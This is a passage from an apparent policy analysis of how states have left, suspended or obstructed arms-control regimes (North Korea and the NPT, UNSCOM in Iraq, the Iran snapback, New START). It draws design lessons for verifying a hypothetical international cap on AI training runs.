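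North Korea's reasons in 2003 also differed from those in its 1993 notice. It now complained that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was planning a pre-emptive attack. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that if North Korea relied on the 1993 notice, it also had to rely on the reasons given there. They doubt that those reasons, complaints about a routine military exercise and biased inspectors, ever met the standard for withdrawal. To use its new reasons, North Korea needed to give a new notice and wait another three months.

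North Korea had the weaker argument, but the other members would have gained only about 90 days by winning it. *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2003), by the American law professor Frederic Kirgis, says the exit might take effect only after three months, or it might take effect at once, because Article X words the notice as a promise and not as a condition of leaving. If it took effect at once, any state that could show harm from the short notice would have a claim to reparation, at least in theory. Du Preez and Potter reported a general view that the exit would take effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement.

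### Who decides?

Bunn and Timerbaev argue from the history of the withdrawal clause that the Security Council can judge a withdrawing state's reasons. The clause's wording comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The first British and American draft of that treaty listed acceptable grounds for leaving, such as a violation by another party, and would have let a departing state call a conference. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted a broader right based on sovereignty, and the three governments compromised on "extraordinary events". When the Americans and Soviets reused the clause for the NPT, they added requirements that a departing state give its reasons and notify the Council.

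Brazil objected that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to take part in withdrawals from treaties. The Soviet delegate answered that hearing the reasons directly from the departing state would help the Council do that job. This exchange shows that the negotiators expected the Council to discuss a withdrawal, but not that a state needs the Council's approval. Article X lets each party decide whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy, and Kirgis notes that the treaty has no procedure for testing whether a state decided in good faith. The United States itself told the NPT's 2005 review conference that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right".

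Whatever Article X means, the UN Charter lets the Security Council act against any threat to peace, with sanctions or force. The Council could have ordered North Korea to stay in the treaty or readmit inspectors. Such an order would have needed nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The Council held a closed meeting on 9 April 2003, the day before the three-month notice period ended. China had already blocked a critical statement, arguing that it would complicate diplomacy. After the meeting, the Council's president told reporters only that members had "expressed their concern". Du Preez and Potter add that the United States did not press for more.

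Other governments objected but did not obtain a ruling. Japan's prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, urged North Korea to reverse its decision at once (*Comment by Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi Concerning North Korea's withdrawal*, 2003). In February 2003 the IAEA's board again found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement, which implied that the agreement still applied. In 2005 the G8 group of large economies called for North Korea's "return to full compliance with the NPT", which Bunn and Timerbaev read as a hint that it was still a member. When du Preez and Potter wrote, the three governments that keep the treaty's records had made no statement on North Korea's status. In 2026 Finke still cites the case as one where members dispute whether an exit was legitimate.

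### What North Korea took with it

Bunn and Rhinelander accuse North Korea of exploiting technology from countries that may have relied on its promise to use it peacefully, but details in their own account make the charge harder to sustain. The Soviet Union had trained North Korean scientists and supplied a research reactor long before North Korea joined the NPT. North Korea joined to get Soviet power reactors, but that project never went beyond a site survey. The fuel rods in the pond came from a reactor that North Korea had copied from a published British design, and their uranium was probably mostly North Korean.

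NPT membership mainly gave North Korea permission to produce plutonium. Governments have usually read the treaty as allowing this as long as members don't put the plutonium in weapons, so North Korea could build up most of what a weapons programme needs while still a member. Its safeguards agreement was to remain in force only while it belonged to the NPT, so by leaving it could claim to end the inspections too and still have the fuel rods.

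An AI treaty could have the same weakness. Under a cap on training runs, State A could legally build a large data centre and fill it with chips, and it would still have the chips the day after it left the treaty.

### Four proposed remedies

Before the 2005 review conference, several governments proposed ways to make such an exit harder. Germany suggested that a state should lose the right to withdraw while it is breaking the treaty. This would have covered North Korea, since the IAEA had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. But North Korea had already sent the inspectors home, and ruling its exit invalid was unlikely to bring it back. The rule also depends on reliable findings of breach, because if an AI verifier wrongly accused State A, A would lose its right to leave.

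The European Union, like Germany, wanted safeguards to continue after a state left the NPT, covering the nuclear facilities it had developed for peaceful purposes. There is a precedent for safeguards without NPT membership. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that North Korea accepted them on two research facilities in 1977, eight years before it joined the treaty. Lasting safeguards would have denied North Korea its claim that the inspections ended with its membership. They would not have kept the cameras on, because North Korea disabled them while everyone still agreed it was a member. But they could make a real difference in the case of a state that wants to leave without provoking its neighbours.

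France and Japan proposed requiring a state that leaves the treaty to return nuclear equipment and materials to the suppliers, and the EU wanted the state to freeze imported equipment until it was returned. Suppliers would have recovered little of importance from North Korea, but the rule would be a bigger threat to a country that depends on imported reactors and fuel. It might also work for AI chips, which a state could return or destroy under supervision, but not for a trained model, because nobody could be sure of recovering every copy.

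ElBaradei suggested that any notice of withdrawal should trigger an automatic review by the Security Council. The Council would then have met in January 2003 instead of April, but China could still have vetoed a decision. Automatic review would be almost useless for an AI treaty between the United States and China, because each could veto any action against itself. A UN panel of former leaders made a more practical proposal, that a notice should prompt immediate verification of the departing state's compliance. Inspectors would then use the notice period to establish what the state had, while it still owed them access.

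None of these proposals became a rule in 2005, because the conference could not agree on any substantive conclusions. Russia favoured new political procedures for withdrawals but did not want to revise the treaty.

### The risk of deterring members

The main objection to all four is that states may refuse to join a treaty they can't easily leave. Bunn and Timerbaev write that the American negotiators of 1963 thought a right to withdraw was important for winning the Senate's consent, because senators might want to resume testing if China started testing. Finke makes a similar point about AI, where a government's view of the risks may change quickly, and adds that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat.

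North Korea's history gives some support to the objection that harsher exit terms deter states from joining. It joined the NPT reluctantly and under Soviet pressure, and harsher terms might have kept it out. The IAEA would then have carried out no inspections under the NPT in 1992, and might not have learned that North Korea's plutonium figures were wrong. The NPT's members could tighten its exit rules now without losing many recruits, since nearly every state has joined, but they would have to agree to the change. An AI treaty with harsh exit terms would risk deterring the leading states at the start, when it most needed them to sign.

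Some of these remedies would be harder for a new member to accept than others. A ban on leaving while in breach would require a state to trust someone else's verdict before it knows how reliable the verdicts will be. A rule against pausing the notice period would require much less. The treaty could let a state revoke its notice at any time but treat a suspended notice as revoked, so that any later exit requires the full notice period again. A state that joined in good faith would give up almost nothing, and North Korea would have had to give another three months' notice in 2003.

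## UN inspectors and the Security Council: who controls the mandate

The weapons inspections in Iraq rested on a UN Security Council order rather than a treaty it could leave. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme, and to admit inspectors. An oil embargo would stay until it had complied. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq accepted these terms to get a ceasefire. They gave it no right to suspend the inspections, and only the Council could end the inspectors' mandate. Even so, the inspections stopped several times in 1997 and 1998 without a Council vote.

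### The bar on American inspectors

Iraq began obstructing inspectors in June 1991, according to a chronology by the Washington Institute, an American think tank. UNSCOM still found a good deal. In May 1997, after it investigated, Iraq admitted using some of its equipment to make the nerve agent VX, according to the UN chronology of UNSCOM's work.

On 29 October 1997 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, wrote to UNSCOM's Australian chairman, Richard Butler, that Iraq would no longer accept Americans on his inspection teams. Six days earlier the Council had threatened Iraq with more sanctions, but China, France and Russia had abstained. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the British ambassador complained that some colleagues "think that oil runs thicker than blood". Iraq probably hoped that a divided Council would do little about a ban on one nationality.

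Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff out on 13 November 1997. Aziz called the measure temporary and argued that no single nationality should dominate an international body, Inter Press Service reported. He also said everyone else could carry on working. Butler instead withdrew most of his staff, leaving a skeleton team to look after the offices and equipment, according to the UN chronology. If he had carried on without the Americans, Iraq would have gained a say over who inspected it and could have objected to the British next. The Council took the same view and issued a statement condemning Iraq for "imposing conditions" on UNSCOM. The Americans returned about a week later, after Russia mediated.

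A state could object to parts of an AI verifier in the same way. If State A were China, it might accept the verifier in principle but refuse to let it run on chips from Nvidia, an American company. State B would then have to decide whether a verifier without the disputed parts was better than none.

### From suspension to bombing

In August 1998 Iraq stopped inspections of new sites but let UNSCOM keep monitoring the sites it already knew. On 31 October it ended the monitoring too. It backed down two weeks later, when American air strikes were about to begin, and the inspectors went back to work.

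On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. An American diplomat advised him to think of his staff's safety, and he withdrew them the next day without waiting for a Council decision. Hours later the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. They said they wanted to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors and to weaken its weapons programmes. The two governments had pressed hardest for inspections, but their bombing helped to end them, because Iraq then refused to let UNSCOM return.

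In December 1998 Richard Butler, the head of the UN inspectors in Iraq, ordered them to leave because of a warning from Washington. People often remember this as Iraq expelling the inspectors, which it had done only to the Americans, in 1997. The withdrawal shows that a state able to bomb the places where inspectors work can stop the inspections, even if the treaty gives it no such power.

### What the United States got from the inspections

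Three weeks after the bombing, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. The reports described two rather different activities.

In the first, the inspectors themselves listened to Iraqi radio traffic. A press report on the Global Policy Forum site dates this to February 1996. According to the report, Iraq seemed to know where the inspectors were going and moved evidence before they arrived, so the United States gave them scanners to find out how Iraq knew. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) adds that the recordings were carried by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for interpretation.

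Recording Iraqi radio traffic arguably fell within UNSCOM's job, since it had to find hidden weapons. But the inspectors were recording Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, so a recording that helped them find a hidden document could also help the United States find Saddam. According to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), American officials called the intelligence a by-product of the inspections and denied that they had worked with UNSCOM to overthrow him.

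The second activity is harder to defend. Gellman (1999) reported in March that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in the UN teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. By all accounts UNSCOM had not authorised this eavesdropping and got nothing from it. A White House spokesman replied that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether UNSCOM had known (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

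Gellman relied on unnamed officials and classified documents, so outsiders could not check the details. But the US government had already admitted receiving intelligence through the inspections. By March its spokesmen had stopped repeating their categorical denials, as the media-watch group FAIR notes. It is therefore well established that the United States gained intelligence from UNSCOM, and fairly likely that some of it came from an operation UNSCOM did not know about.

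The reported eavesdropping gave Iraq a real grievance. The Council had ordered it to reveal its weapons, not its leader's movements, and two of the states receiving the recordings, the United States and Britain, later bombed it. But Iraq had been obstructing inspectors for almost five years before the reported eavesdropping began, so spying can't explain most of its conduct. There was also a narrower remedy than a halt. In 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and using the monitoring only to carry out Council resolutions (Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*).

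On balance, the spying could have justified a short pause while the UN changed who ran the inspections, but hardly an indefinite end to them. But only the Security Council could grant Iraq such a pause, and the United States had a veto there. An AI treaty could let a state that suspects a leak demand a brief halt and an outside investigation, while the meters kept recording under seal.

The design of the verifier would prevent some spying but not all of it. In the example from the first section, the machine in State C releases only a one-line finding for each state, so B should learn nothing else from A's records. But a technician who installed a power meter in A's data centre could hide a microphone in it, and reading the verifier's code would not reveal it.

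### Nearly four years without inspectors

The Arms Control Association wrote in early 1999 that the spying reports may have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The Council did not agree on a replacement until that December, when it created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which employed its own inspectors. France, Russia and China abstained. The resolution also offered to suspend sanctions after 120 days of good cooperation, according to the Washington Institute, but Iraq still refused to admit inspectors. Iraq agreed to let them in in September 2002, under threat of an American invasion, and inspections resumed on 27 November. By then Iraq had gone three years and eleven months without inspections, apart from a yearly IAEA check on its declared nuclear material.

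The American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had made more. The New York Times (1999) had therefore been wrong when it judged in January 1999 that Iraq's chances of rebuilding a secret arsenal "look good". Iraq did use the years without inspectors to build missiles with a somewhat longer range than the 150 kilometres the Council allowed. UNMOVIC discovered their range within weeks of returning and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them.

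The more serious consequence of the four-year gap in inspections was that nobody outside Iraq knew it no longer had chemical or biological weapons. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that it did, and they had no recent inspections to correct them. UNMOVIC then worked in Iraq for almost four months and found no stockpiles. Its inspectors left in March 2003, again after a warning from Washington, and the United States invaded anyway. It is therefore hard to say how far the gap contributed to the war, though four years of records would have been harder to dismiss than four months. Iraq had also deprived itself of the best way to show that it no longer had the weapons.

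If State A shuts out the verifier because it believes State B is using it to spy, A may also have no way to prove later that it kept to the cap, even if it did so throughout and was right about the spying.

### Mandates that end unless the Council renews them

By 1999 Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, but it couldn't do so with a veto because UNSCOM's mandate had no end date. Ending the mandate required a new Security Council resolution, which needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Any permanent member can therefore keep an open-ended mandate in force by blocking a resolution to end it. If a mandate has an expiry date, a permanent member can end it by vetoing its renewal.

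In 2015 the Council set up a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban on these weapons, to establish who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team's mandate expired unless the Council renewed it each year. On 24 October 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal. Two days later the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that April. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the site. In November it vetoed two more draft resolutions, the second of which would have extended the work by only 30 days, and the investigation ended.

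The OPCW's members partly made up for the loss in June 2018, when they voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia voted against this too, but no state has a veto in the OPCW.

The panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea ended in the same way. On 28 March 2024, thirteen members voted to renew it for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia had wanted an end date for the sanctions as well, which the United States and its allies refused to accept. Russia also had a more direct interest in ending the panel, whose last report, some 600 pages long, described Russia's own violations of the sanctions (Kenyon, 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*). Because the panel had to be renewed every year, a state it was investigating could end it with a veto.

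The United States and ten of its partners later set up their own team to report on North Korea. The team can publish evidence, but it isn't shared by rival states, so Russia and China can dismiss its findings as one side's work.

### Resolution 2231: the default reversed

In July 2015 Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States) agreed on limits to Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. If Iran broke the deal, the Western powers would want to restore the UN sanctions, but Russia or China could be expected to veto the move. The negotiators therefore wrote a procedure, known as the snapback, under which a veto could not block the sanctions' return.

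Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing by an independent group that follows the Council, sets out the steps:

1. A state in the deal believes that another is guilty of "significant non-performance". It takes the complaint to a joint commission of the participants, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that fails, the state notifies the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
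3. If no member has proposed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
4. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution before the 30 days are up, the old sanctions return automatically.

The resolution in step 3 needs nine votes and no veto. Because it would keep the sanctions lifted, any permanent member that wants them back can veto it. Russia and China can vote for continued relief but cannot use a veto to preserve it. A complaint could take at most about 65 days to bring the sanctions back, and the complaining state would need no one's consent.

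### August and September 2025

Any snapback had to be finished by 18 October 2025. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on that date, and the Council would then stop considering Iran's nuclear programme.

France, Germany and Britain sent their notification on 28 August 2025. They accused Iran of restricting inspectors and holding more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They had already offered to extend Resolution 2231 temporarily if Iran let inspectors back into its nuclear sites, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The snapback was therefore a means of bargaining as well as a penalty, and Russia's representative called it "blackmail", according to the UN summary of the debate. But it differed from hostage-taking because the three states wanted to restore the checks, and carrying out their threat would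 not stop any.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the required draft on 8 September. On 19 September, four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension to give diplomacy more time. It failed by the same margin, according to the UN summary of that meeting. The 30 days ran out on 27 September, and the UN Secretariat told governments that the sanctions were back in force.

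### Was the snapback valid?

Russia and China denied that the snapback had happened. Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". The two states made three main objections.

They argued, first, that the Europeans had skipped the initial step, a complaint to the joint commission. In its letter of August 2025, in the UN (2025) records, Russia treats this complaint as the start of the process. The Europeans replied that they had made the complaint in January 2020. They had, but they then suspended it and relied on it five years later to go to the Council. North Korea had tried something similar in 2003 with its suspended notice of withdrawal. The Europeans had the better case, because the resolution only encourages states to use the commission first, and the 30-day period starts when a participant notifies the Council of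 what it "believes" to be significant non-performance. Still, a clause on how long a suspended complaint remains valid would have prevented the dispute.

Russia and Iran also said that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits, and so had lost the right to invoke it. The United States had faced a stronger form of this objection in August 2020, when it tried to trigger the snapback after leaving the deal in 2018. It claimed that Resolution 2231 still counted it as a participant, but almost no other Council member agreed. Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres cited the uncertainty in a letter. The Secretariat did not restore the sanctions. France, Germany and Britain had never left the deal, so the 2020 objection did not apply to them.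 It is less clear whether a state accused of breaking a deal can still enforce it, and Resolution 2231 does not address the question.

Russia, China and Iran held that even a valid snapback would have been pointless, because Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and its expiry removed the subject from the Council's agenda. The Europeans answered that the old sanctions had returned three weeks earlier and that nothing in the resolution cancelled them again. The UN's 2025 report on the resolution lists the letters from both sides but does not resolve the dispute.

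These disputes matter because somebody still has to announce that an "automatic" rule has taken effect. In 2020 the Secretariat waited for the Council to agree, so nothing changed, but in 2025 it acted. Iran complained of this difference in a letter of 28 September 2025 (UN 2025) and accused the Secretariat of taking sides. An AI treaty with a similar rule would have to name who makes the announcement, and should also say whether a state that has left the treaty can trigger the rule.

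### Sanctions without a monitor

The snapback restored the sanctions, along with a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to report violations. But the panel still needed the Council's agreement to operate. Every Council member had to approve its experts, and its mandate would expire after a year unless the Council renewed it.

In April 2026 Russia and China rejected all eight experts the Secretariat had proposed, and the Iran sanctions committee had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). At a meeting on 9 June they tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee at all. They lost the vote 11 to 2 and could not block the discussion, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. According to the UN summary of the meeting, Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime.

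On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel for monitoring UN sanctions on Iran (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The panel had never had a member. Eleven Security Council members voted for the renewal, and Britain insisted that the sanctions remained binding on every UN member. *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (Business Standard, 2026) mentions a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea, as one possible substitute. One state could thus end the official monitoring of the sanctions, just as one state had been able to restore them. The snapback also did not return inspectors to Iran's nuclear sites, because Iran controls access to them.

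### The default and the voting rule

The Council used the same voting rule in all these cases. If the ordinary default had applied to Iran in 2025, the Europeans would have had to propose new sanctions. They would probably have found nine votes, since nine members voted against continued relief, but Russia or China would have vetoed the resolution. Instead, the sanctions returned because the Council had to vote to continue the relief and did not. Likewise, the North Korea panel would have survived in 2024 if its mandate had continued until the Council voted to end it.

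Removing the veto would also have saved the North Korea panel, which had thirteen votes in its favor. But the permanent members will not give up their vetoes. All five did accept a reversed default for one agreement in 2015, though Russia and China may be less willing to accept another after seeing how the first one ended.

In an agreement between only two states, the default matters even more. A and B can't outvote each other, so any decision that needs a vote needs both of them. If their verifier's mandate expires every January, either of them can end it by declining to renew it, and can name a price for its signature each December. If the mandate continues until both agree to end it, neither can do this, but A may be stuck with a faulty verifier because B likes the results. (AI chips that stop when their licence expires would apply a default to the computing itself.)

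A and B could make different choices for different parts of the system. They could let the meters and monthly findings continue during a dispute but require both states' signatures for any penalty. They would also have to cover the less visible decisions that the Iran panel depended on. If both states must approve each new operator, budget and software update, B can eventually stop the verifier by withholding approval, without changing the mandate.

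## New START: suspending inspections without leaving

In February 2023 Russia stopped following the verification rules of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It did not withdraw, and it promised to stay within the limits. The United States called the suspension invalid and began withholding its own data. The treaty remained formally in force until it expired on 5 February 2026.

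### What the treaty let each side see

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed.

Each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The treaty therefore required the two sides to exchange databases of their forces twice a year, including the number of warheads at each missile base. Between updates, each side had to notify the other when a weapon moved or changed status. Every missile and bomber had a unique code, so the other side could follow it from one notice to the next.

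Inspectors checked these declarations. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts didn't know which missile the inspectors would choose, so a false declaration about any missile was risky.

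The Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body, had to meet at least twice a year to deal with disputes. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, exchanged 25,449 notifications and held 19 commission meetings, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law.

Article XIV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (U.S. State Department, 2010) has a supreme-interests clause like the ABM Treaty's, but with three months' notice instead of six. It has no provision for suspension. It also limited the treaty to ten years, plus an extension of no more than five. The two governments used the full extension in 2021, so the treaty had to end in 2026 whatever happened to the inspections.

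### From a shared pause to a suspension

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic, but they kept exchanging data and notifications. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Within a day, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt from inspection.

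The treaty's protocol allowed temporary exemptions, but the United States objected that these were for specific conditions at particular sites, and that Russia had not named any. Russia complained that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from flying to the United States, so that only the Americans could inspect. The United States replied that nothing was stopping the Russian inspectors from coming.

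In November Russia called off the commission's next session four days before it was due to start. It blamed the "extremely negative situation" in relations with Washington and then refused to set a new date. The commission was the obvious place to resolve the travel complaint, so Russia's avoiding it made the complaint look more like a pretext.

In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing the inspections and the meeting. Vladimir Putin announced the suspension on 21 February. Russia notified the United States on 28 February and stopped sending treaty notifications the same day. The suspension took one week, compared with the three months a withdrawal would have taken.

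Putin said that Russia would not resume implementation unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. With these demands, which went far beyond visas, Russia was holding the treaty hostage, but the attempt failed. American officials said that the suspension would not deter support for Ukraine, according to the Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

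### The two legal cases

Russia invoked two of the Vienna Convention's grounds for suspending a treaty, material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances. It accused the United States of exceeding the treaty's limits, because it wanted to keep counting some submarine launch tubes and bombers that it did not accept had been permanently converted. It also said that American restrictions had impaired inspections. Russia argued that circumstances had changed because the United States was now openly seeking its "strategic defeat", contrary to the principles in the treaty's preamble, and that nobody would have signed the treaty without those principles.

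The United States denied any breach and called the suspension "legally invalid". It considered Russia still bound by the whole treaty, so it counted every missed notification as a further violation.

Russia's complaint about the launch tubes and bombers was serious. In March 2023 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum, so counting one more would have put it over the limit. But the commission existed to settle such questions, and Russia was refusing to meet. The argument from changed circumstances was weaker. Relations were much worse than in 2010, but a limit on a rival's warheads is at least as useful when relations are bad. Russia was also promising to respect the limits, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the treaty had lost its basis. No court ruled on the dispute.

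The United States responded with countermeasures instead of suspending the treaty in return. A state taking countermeasures withholds some of what it owes to another state that has broken an obligation to it. International law allows this if the response is proportionate, reversible and aimed at bringing the other state back into compliance. Washington could therefore stop sending data while still insisting that the treaty bound both sides.

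The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four countermeasures. On 30 March, the United States withheld its twice-yearly database after confirming that Russia would not send its own. From 1 June, it also withheld notifications and missile-test data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The United States told Russia about these steps in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance.

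### What stopped and what continued

By the summer of 2023 most of the verification had stopped on both sides, but some related commitments had survived.

| Measure | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Refused them from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly databases | Sent none after the September 2022 update | Withheld them from March 2023, but published its totals in May |
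| Notices about individual weapons | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
| Data from missile tests | Refused to agree on which tests to cover | Withheld from June 2023 |
| Joint commission | Refused to meet from November 2022 | Proposed an emergency session in March 2023 |
| Advance notice of missile launches | Continued | Continued |
| Limits on weapons | Promised to respect them | Said that it respected them |

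The launch notices were the most important measure that continued, because they reduce the risk that one side mistakes a test for an attack. They continued because a separate 1988 agreement also required them. State A and State B could likewise put warnings about dangerous AI incidents in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over the meters in A's data centre would not also end the warnings.

Both countries also still had their satellites. The United States considered the suspension invalid, so in its view the treaty's ban on interfering with those satellites remained in force.

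### What each government could still confirm

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But the United States could not certify that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia was probably close to that limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

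The uncertainty arose partly because Russia happened to be so close to the limit. Its last declaration, for September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum, so two more would have exceeded it. The missing data would have mattered less if Russia had been 200 warheads below. According to the report, even inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. Still, the State Department did not find that Russia's non-compliance threatened American national security. A few extra warheads would add little to the more than 1,500 that Russia had already deployed.

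Russia's position is harder to judge from public sources. It knew the American totals for March 2023, including 1,419 deployed warheads, because Washington had published them. But the United States was withholding far more data than it published, and Russia had no inspectors to check the totals. By boycotting the commission, Russia had given up its best chance to resolve its complaint about the converted launch tubes and bombers.

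A and B could not tolerate small violations as easily, because a single hidden training run might be all that A needed. They could reduce the problem by setting the cap well below the level they consider dangerous, so that an overrun too small for outside intelligence to detect would do little harm. But they would have to agree on that level, which may fall as algorithms improve.

### Expiry, and what has replaced the treaty

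In June 2023 the United States proposed talks without preconditions on what would follow New START. By late November Russia had shown no sign of being ready for them, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future*. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for one more year after it expired if the United States did the same.

His offer did not include verification. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* reports that some experts therefore doubted his good faith, while others suggested restarting inspections and data exchanges before the treaty ended, to establish a baseline for an informal extension. Neither resumed. Donald Trump first said the offer sounded "like a good idea", but in January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

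After New START expired, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would keep to the old limits as long as Washington did. Antiwar.com reported in *State Department Official* that an American official said he knew of no informal understanding to that effect. If both sides are keeping to the limits, they have no legal obligation to do so and no agreed way to check.

The expiry also ended the treaty's ban on interfering with satellites, a ban that had become more important once the inspectors were gone. The yearly compliance reports to the US Senate ended too, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t*, because the Senate had required them as a condition of approving the treaty. Their public versions were one of the few open sources on Russian compliance.

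Without New START's limits, either country could now expand its deployed arsenal fairly quickly by loading more warheads onto missiles it already has. The breakout time is therefore much shorter than it was for missile defences under the ABM Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team for New START, warned senators that Russia could "sprint ahead" if the United States began such an expansion.

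As of December 2026, no new treaty has replaced New START. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their declaration promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026). According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a mechanism for communicating in a crisis. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told Interfax that he saw no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well.

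Trump wants China in any new treaty. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and it insists that they make deep cuts first. Any new agreement would also start with poor information, because Russia's last declaration is more than four years old and no American inspector has counted warheads at a Russian base since early 2020.

### Two other suspensions

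Russia had earlier suspended the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals and provided for data exchanges and inspections. Russia announced the suspension in July 2007, and it took effect in December. The treaty had no suspension clause, but Russia waited about 150 days, the notice period for a withdrawal. Its main complaint was that NATO members had not ratified an updated version of the treaty. They were waiting for Russia to remove its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Unlike in the New START suspension, Russia said that it no longer considered itself bound by the treaty's limits on weapons.

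NATO members objected but kept sending Russia their data for almost four years. In November 2011, with Russia's suspension still in place, they stopped sending Russia data but continued the exchange with the other members. The suspension lasted nearly 16 years, until Russia formally withdrew in November 2023.

NATO members then suspended the treaty themselves. The United States argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed, an argument it had rejected when Russia made it about New START nine months earlier. The American case was stronger, since Russia had just left the treaty and was at war with Ukraine, another party to it. But the episode suggests that governments judge this argument partly by who is making it.

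Ukraine's suspension of the 1997 landmine convention in July 2025 was different, because Ukraine had no quick lawful way to leave. A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were at peace and withdrew with six months' notice. Ukraine was fighting Russia, which had never joined the convention and was using mines heavily. Ukraine argued that the invasion had fundamentally changed circumstances since it joined.

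Several other members objected that the convention doesn't permit suspension and bans mines "under any circumstances". They had the better legal argument, because the rule against leaving during a war would be pointless if a state at war could suspend the convention instead. But Ukraine had a strong military reason to use mines, and the objections did not persuade it.

### Would a suspension clause have helped?

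None of the three treaties had a suspension clause, but their members suspended them anyway. Omitting such a clause is therefore a weak way to prevent suspension. But including one could make suspension more likely, since a state that would hesitate to break a treaty openly might be willing to use a right to pause it.

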